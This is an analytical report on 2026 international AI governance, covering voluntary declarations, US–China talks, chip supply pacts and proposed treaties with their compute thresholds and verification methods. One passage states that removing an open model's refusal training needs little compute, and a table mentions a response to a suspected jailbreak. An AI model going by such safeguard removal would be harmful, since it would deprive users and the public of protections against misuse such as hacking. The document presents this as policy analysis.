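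### Promises to test models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the declaration, which did not call for a slowdown in AI development. According to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek news report, companies would have to test models before putting them on the market and give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.

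They also want UN members to consider a new international institution. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian-language account, says the institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. President Stubb of Finland said he would prefer a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

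Mandatory tests before release would matter most for open weights, if posting a free download counts as putting a model on the market. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the declaration. It therefore has little influence over the companies that train the most capable models, since nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese.

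Eight days later, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, sets out four layers of checks:

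- controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, for instance for skill at hacking or for help with biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies agreed on no common auditor or test method. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argues that nobody could ever prove a company had broken the central promise, because it begins "we believe each company should implement". The pact's closing paragraph says that the companies "are committed to doing this" but attaches no penalty.

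Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that such codes still cannot "simply be brushed aside" when calls for regulation are growing. That seems fair, since a company that skipped its audit would have to explain why after the next accident, but the codes constrain companies only weakly.

The Accord does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Nobody can monitor weights running on other people's machines, so an open developer could carry out only part of the Accord's first layer. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the 2026 letter against "premature restrictions on open models". The Accord does not cover chips, even though Nvidia signed it.

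### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later in the same week as the UN declaration. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

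Neither government offered to restrain its own development. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he would rather not open American AI work to China while the United States was ahead.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's Xinhua news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI "under human control". It is difficult to hold either side to the agreement because it is unwritten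 and they describe it differently.

The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting. According to The News' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding and that America's technological lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the dialogue covers accidents and military use, while both governments continue to compete over chips and weights.

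### Pax Silica and its unnamed inputs

The United States has been more willing to discuss inputs with its partners. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of silicon and the other minerals chipmakers need, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

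On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full: the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The signatories promise to protect "sensitive technologies", which include "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and inputs used to produce them", but they do not specify the inputs.

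Chips plainly fit the definition, and a government could read "software" as including weights and "inputs" as including training data. But the definition covers only technology whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give them a serious advantage, or whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks. Weights stolen from a closed model easily meet this test. Published weights are a poor fit because the developer has authorised everyone to have them, although "misuse" could arguably cover them. The only explicit mention of data is about leaks from infrastructure such as ports and communications networks.

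The Declaration contains no control list, threshold or licence requirement. It proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security, which could fill in the details later. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, so the ten signatories could not by themselves coordinate controls on ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, is more specific about what AI depends on. It lists critical minerals, energy, compute and semiconductor manufacturing, which are all physical inputs.

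Ten days after the signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that AI depends on open-source work and a division of labour between countries, so excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a market. Xi has promoted an alternative, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At a summit in November 2025 he said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

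Developing countries made much the same complaint about the nuclear and chemical suppliers. China's case is stronger in one respect, because the San Francisco text sets no conditions that outsiders could meet to gain access, whereas a country that wanted a reactor could buy one after accepting safeguards. However, China also uses its own supplies as leverage. It restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs, and it has proposed export licences for its largest models. India, long a critic of supplier groups, is a member, so the group is not made up only of rich Western countries.

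### Coverage, instrument by instrument

The table compares these texts with the main national rules. "Lapsed" includes rules that a government revoked, repealed or withdrew. A dash means the instrument has no specific provision.

| Instrument | Status | Chips | Closed weights | Open weights | Training data | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules (2022–2026) | Binding | Licences by speed and destination; some remote access | – | – | – | – |
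| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Lapsed | Reports on large clusters | Reports on training plans and security | Same reports, plus a study | Lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences | Reports of test results |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Lapsed | Licences and country caps | Export licence from 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | – | – |
| US order to Anthropic (June 2026) | Lapsed | – | Licence for any foreigner's access | – | – | Response to a suspected jailbreak |
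| US bulk data rule (2025) | Binding | – | – | – | Limits on transfers of Americans' personal data | – |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding | – | Documentation; protection against theft above 10^25 FLOP | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Copyright policy and public summary | Tests of models with systemic risk |
| California and New York laws | Binding (New York from 2027) | – | Safety plans above 10^26 FLOP | Same as closed | – | Left to each company's plan |
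| China's export catalogue (October 2026) | Draft | Some chip designs and cluster methods | Licence for the largest or highest-ranked models | Automatic licence for first publication | "Important data" can trigger a licence | Top-ten rank can trigger a licence |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify | – | – | – | Privacy | Tests before first use, where appropriate |
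| UN-week declaration (September 2026) | Voluntary | – | – | – | – | Call for mandatory tests |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | – | – | – | – | Company monitoring and outside audits |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Voluntary | – | – | – | – | – |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Voluntary | Implied | Possibly implied | Unclear | Unclear | – |

No rule in force prohibits developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain size or capability. The international texts are most specific about testing, but they either make it voluntary or let each state decide when it is appropriate.

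### The Secure Chips Agreement

Two research proposals would make inputs central to a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows the design of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which exporters supply nuclear material only under safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards for large training runs and check whether states enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

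Belfield would build up to this in four phases. First, chipmakers would give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Second, auditors would trace who was responsible for each chip and make random checks. Third, new chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the fourth phase.

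The reason for choosing chips is that few companies make them. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not protect a country for long.

None of the four phases deals with training data or weights that are already public. A state that lost access to chips could still download a model and run it on the chips it already had. Belfield's plans for national regulation do more about unreleased weights. Companies would have to protect them from theft, and regulators might eventually decide whether a risky model could be deployed. The agreement would not ban research, but Belfield expects it to encourage work on training methods that need fewer chips.

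The plan depends on Belfield's assumption that frontier training would become too expensive for any start-up or open-source group. The largest training runs have grown, but Chinese companies have published models trained with around 5 × 10^24 FLOP that are only months behind the best closed ones. Belfield also expected states to accept inspections in return for chips, but that incentive has weakened. In 2026, Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved. The offer would probably still appeal to countries with no chip industry.

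Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide states into haves and have-nots, and that it might antagonise China, which he expects to remain outside the agency at first. He replies that American export controls already do these things, and that his agreement would at least give an excluded country a way back in. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the export controls, but it does not address the objection that a system without China would leave out the source of most of the leading open models.

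### A draft treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft limits training as follows:

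| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The worked example from earlier sections, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is nine times the limit. DeepSeek-V3 would also have been illegal, and so would the DNA model Evo 2, unless the technical body had granted one of the draft's exceptions for uses such as medicine. The small models in the Deep Ignorance study of data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP each, so even that safety experiment would have needed an exception or approval from both governments' inspectors.

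To enforce these limits, the draft requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect few individuals. The threshold is strict compared with current law, as the American rule on remote access starts at 47 times as much computing power.

The number 16 comes from how long a hidden cluster would take to break the rules. If each chip achieves half of 10^15 operations a second:

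16 × 0.5 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

10^22 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

Scher and colleagues give half these times, two years to reach the ban and 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At either speed, someone with a single unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold in days or weeks but would need years to reach the ban. A group that secretly linked ten such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months at the slower speed. The draft forbids this by counting linked clusters as one, but inspectors could enforce that rule only if they found the clusters.

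Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using open weights that already exist, so they try only to prevent large modifications. Retraining the example model with 1% of its original compute would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the cap, and would need the inspectors' approval. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B with 1% of its original compute would exceed the cap.

Removing a model's refusal training takes far less compute than 10^22 FLOP, so the draft treaty would not cover it at all. This is consistent with the draft's purpose, since an old model without its safeguards is not a superintelligence. But even this treaty, which is much stricter than anything governments have discussed, would therefore do little about criminals who use today's open models for hacking.

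The cluster limit would affect some users of the largest models. A model with two trillion parameters, which needs at least 25 H100s, would have to run in a monitored facility. But the draft counts chips by speed, and an H200 is as fast as an H100 but has far more memory (141 gigabytes). Sixteen H200s could therefore hold the same model, with little memory to spare, without exceeding the limit.

Developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, under supervision and with protection against copying. Inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods. The rules do not list dangerous subjects that developers must leave out of training data, so a company could include virology papers. However, the technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

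The draft's most radical provision would restrict research on better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster chips. The technical body would sort this research into monitored and banned classes, and members could not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned class. Publishing such research could be an offence under the draft, whereas export law exempts published information.

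Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then develop it without telling the inspectors. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A ban on publishing ordinary computer science would affect many more people and be harder to justify in court, because the danger is less certain than that of a bomb design.

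Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their draft: the lost benefits of better AI, secrets that might leak during inspections, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They also accept that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps. Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them.

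### What inspectors could check

Both proposals need some way to detect cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined ways to do this, assuming that a well-resourced government was trying to cheat. They concluded that most of the methods would need years of research before anyone could use them.

Chips are the easiest input to check. Inspectors could immediately begin counting them in any data centre that let inspectors in, and could leave cameras to show whether anyone removed chips. Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what inspectors could expect to find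 without informants.

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. One method of checking resembles the stock audits at nuclear plants. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. They then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for an illegal training run. At the speed assumed above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3% of them to rule out such a run. The reruns would also have to take place on computers that both governments trusted, and no such facility exists.

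A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. For the example model, each full set of corrections that chips share during training is 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, whereas an answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else, which could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They consider this feasible with small changes to existing equipment. However, developers are learning to train with less communication, as the volunteers behind Covenant-72B did over the ordinary internet, so the method may become less reliable.

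For closed weights, the main problem is confirming that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that neither side can look into. Evaluators could test the weights there without seeing them, and later check that the deployed version was identical. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could keep out a determined state. Even a perfectly secure environment would only confirm that the right model was tested, and they describe the tests themselves as immature.

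This approach does not work for open weights, because an inspector can easily confirm that a file matches a published model but cannot count the copies or find out who has altered one in private.

Training data falls in between. If a developer hands over its data and code, inspectors can read them and rerun part of the training to check whether they produce the declared result. But inspectors cannot prove that the developer has handed over everything, including data used in a separate run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart place considerable hope for such gaps in interviews and whistleblowers, which work for every input and need no new technology.

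### How far the comparison with weapons treaties goes

Proposals for AI treaties often start from nuclear and chemical treaties. In *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (2024), Wasil and colleagues studied nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements and drew lessons for AI about strong verification, incentives to join and rules that can adapt to new technology. These lessons are sensible, but how well they transfer depends on which input is being governed.

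Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied, so a stock audit like those nuclear inspectors carry out would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy. A state that has enriched 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one bomb must repeat all the enrichment for the next. Someone with a 200-gigabyte set of weights can send a copy over a gigabit connection in 27 minutes and still have the original.

Bacteria are a closer comparison for AI models, because a thief can grow a large stock from a small sample. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because it has no inspectors, but its general-purpose criterion bans agents based on the purpose for which they are held. A similar rule could make it illegal to keep or adapt a model of any size for an attack, though police would rarely know whom to investigate.

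Chips fit the nuclear comparison better, and Belfield likens AI training to enriching uranium. Both need expensive equipment from a few suppliers, and both happen in large buildings that use a lot of power. But the same chips can run a translation service in the morning and an illegal training job in the afternoon with no change to the hardware, so inspectors would have to do more than count chips. Trained models can also be copied, so they don't stay scarce after leaving the facility as enriched uranium does.

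In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) objects on political grounds, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one side had concluded that it could not win. The START treaties, for instance, set the same ceilings for both. By contrast, Mahmood puts China's production of computing power at about 4% of America's, and says some American officials want to extend the US lead in AI to two years before negotiating.

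The NPT is a counterexample, since nearly every country accepted a treaty that let five keep their nuclear weapons. But the other countries received promises of nuclear technology and disarmament in return, and most were not competing with the superpowers. The treaty suggests that smaller states might accept unequal rules on chips in exchange for benefits, as Belfield proposes. It is a weaker precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's draft would impose the same ceiling on both, which would require more of the leader, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he would refuse.

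### The case for regulating capability alone

Governments could avoid many of these problems by ignoring inputs and regulating only what a finished model can do. A model that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software is dangerous whether it took 10^26 FLOP or 10^24, and whether its developer bought chips, rented them or distilled a competitor's model. A capability rule would also not restrict a huge but harmless model. It would avoid China's objection to exclusive clubs because it would not need a list of countries that may buy chips. The UN-week declaration comes close to this position, with mandatory tests and with meetings when a model crosses a capability threshold.

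Supporters of compute limits mostly agree that capability is the better measure in principle. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to use it, but nobody can confidently predict before training a model what it will be able to do.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) worry instead that tests find only the dangers testers thought to look for. They would use a compute threshold to decide when training must stop, and tests to keep the threshold up to date. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a third of the compute, for example, regulators could lower the threshold to a third of its previous level. The tests would then only have to measure general ability, which is easier than detecting every possible danger.

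How serious these objections are depends on what a government fears. If it fears that training a superintelligence is itself dangerous, testing the model afterwards is too late. This objection is weaker when the question is whether to publish weights, because the model already exists and the developer still holds the only copies. Testers can then retrain it as an attacker would and see what it can do. They may miss a danger, but a compute threshold would not have revealed it either.

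Capability rules would still need an authority that could delay a model's publication after a bad test result, and the voluntary declarations create none. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act come closest, but the Commission could not run demanding tests on every published model, and it mostly chooses which ones to examine by their training compute.
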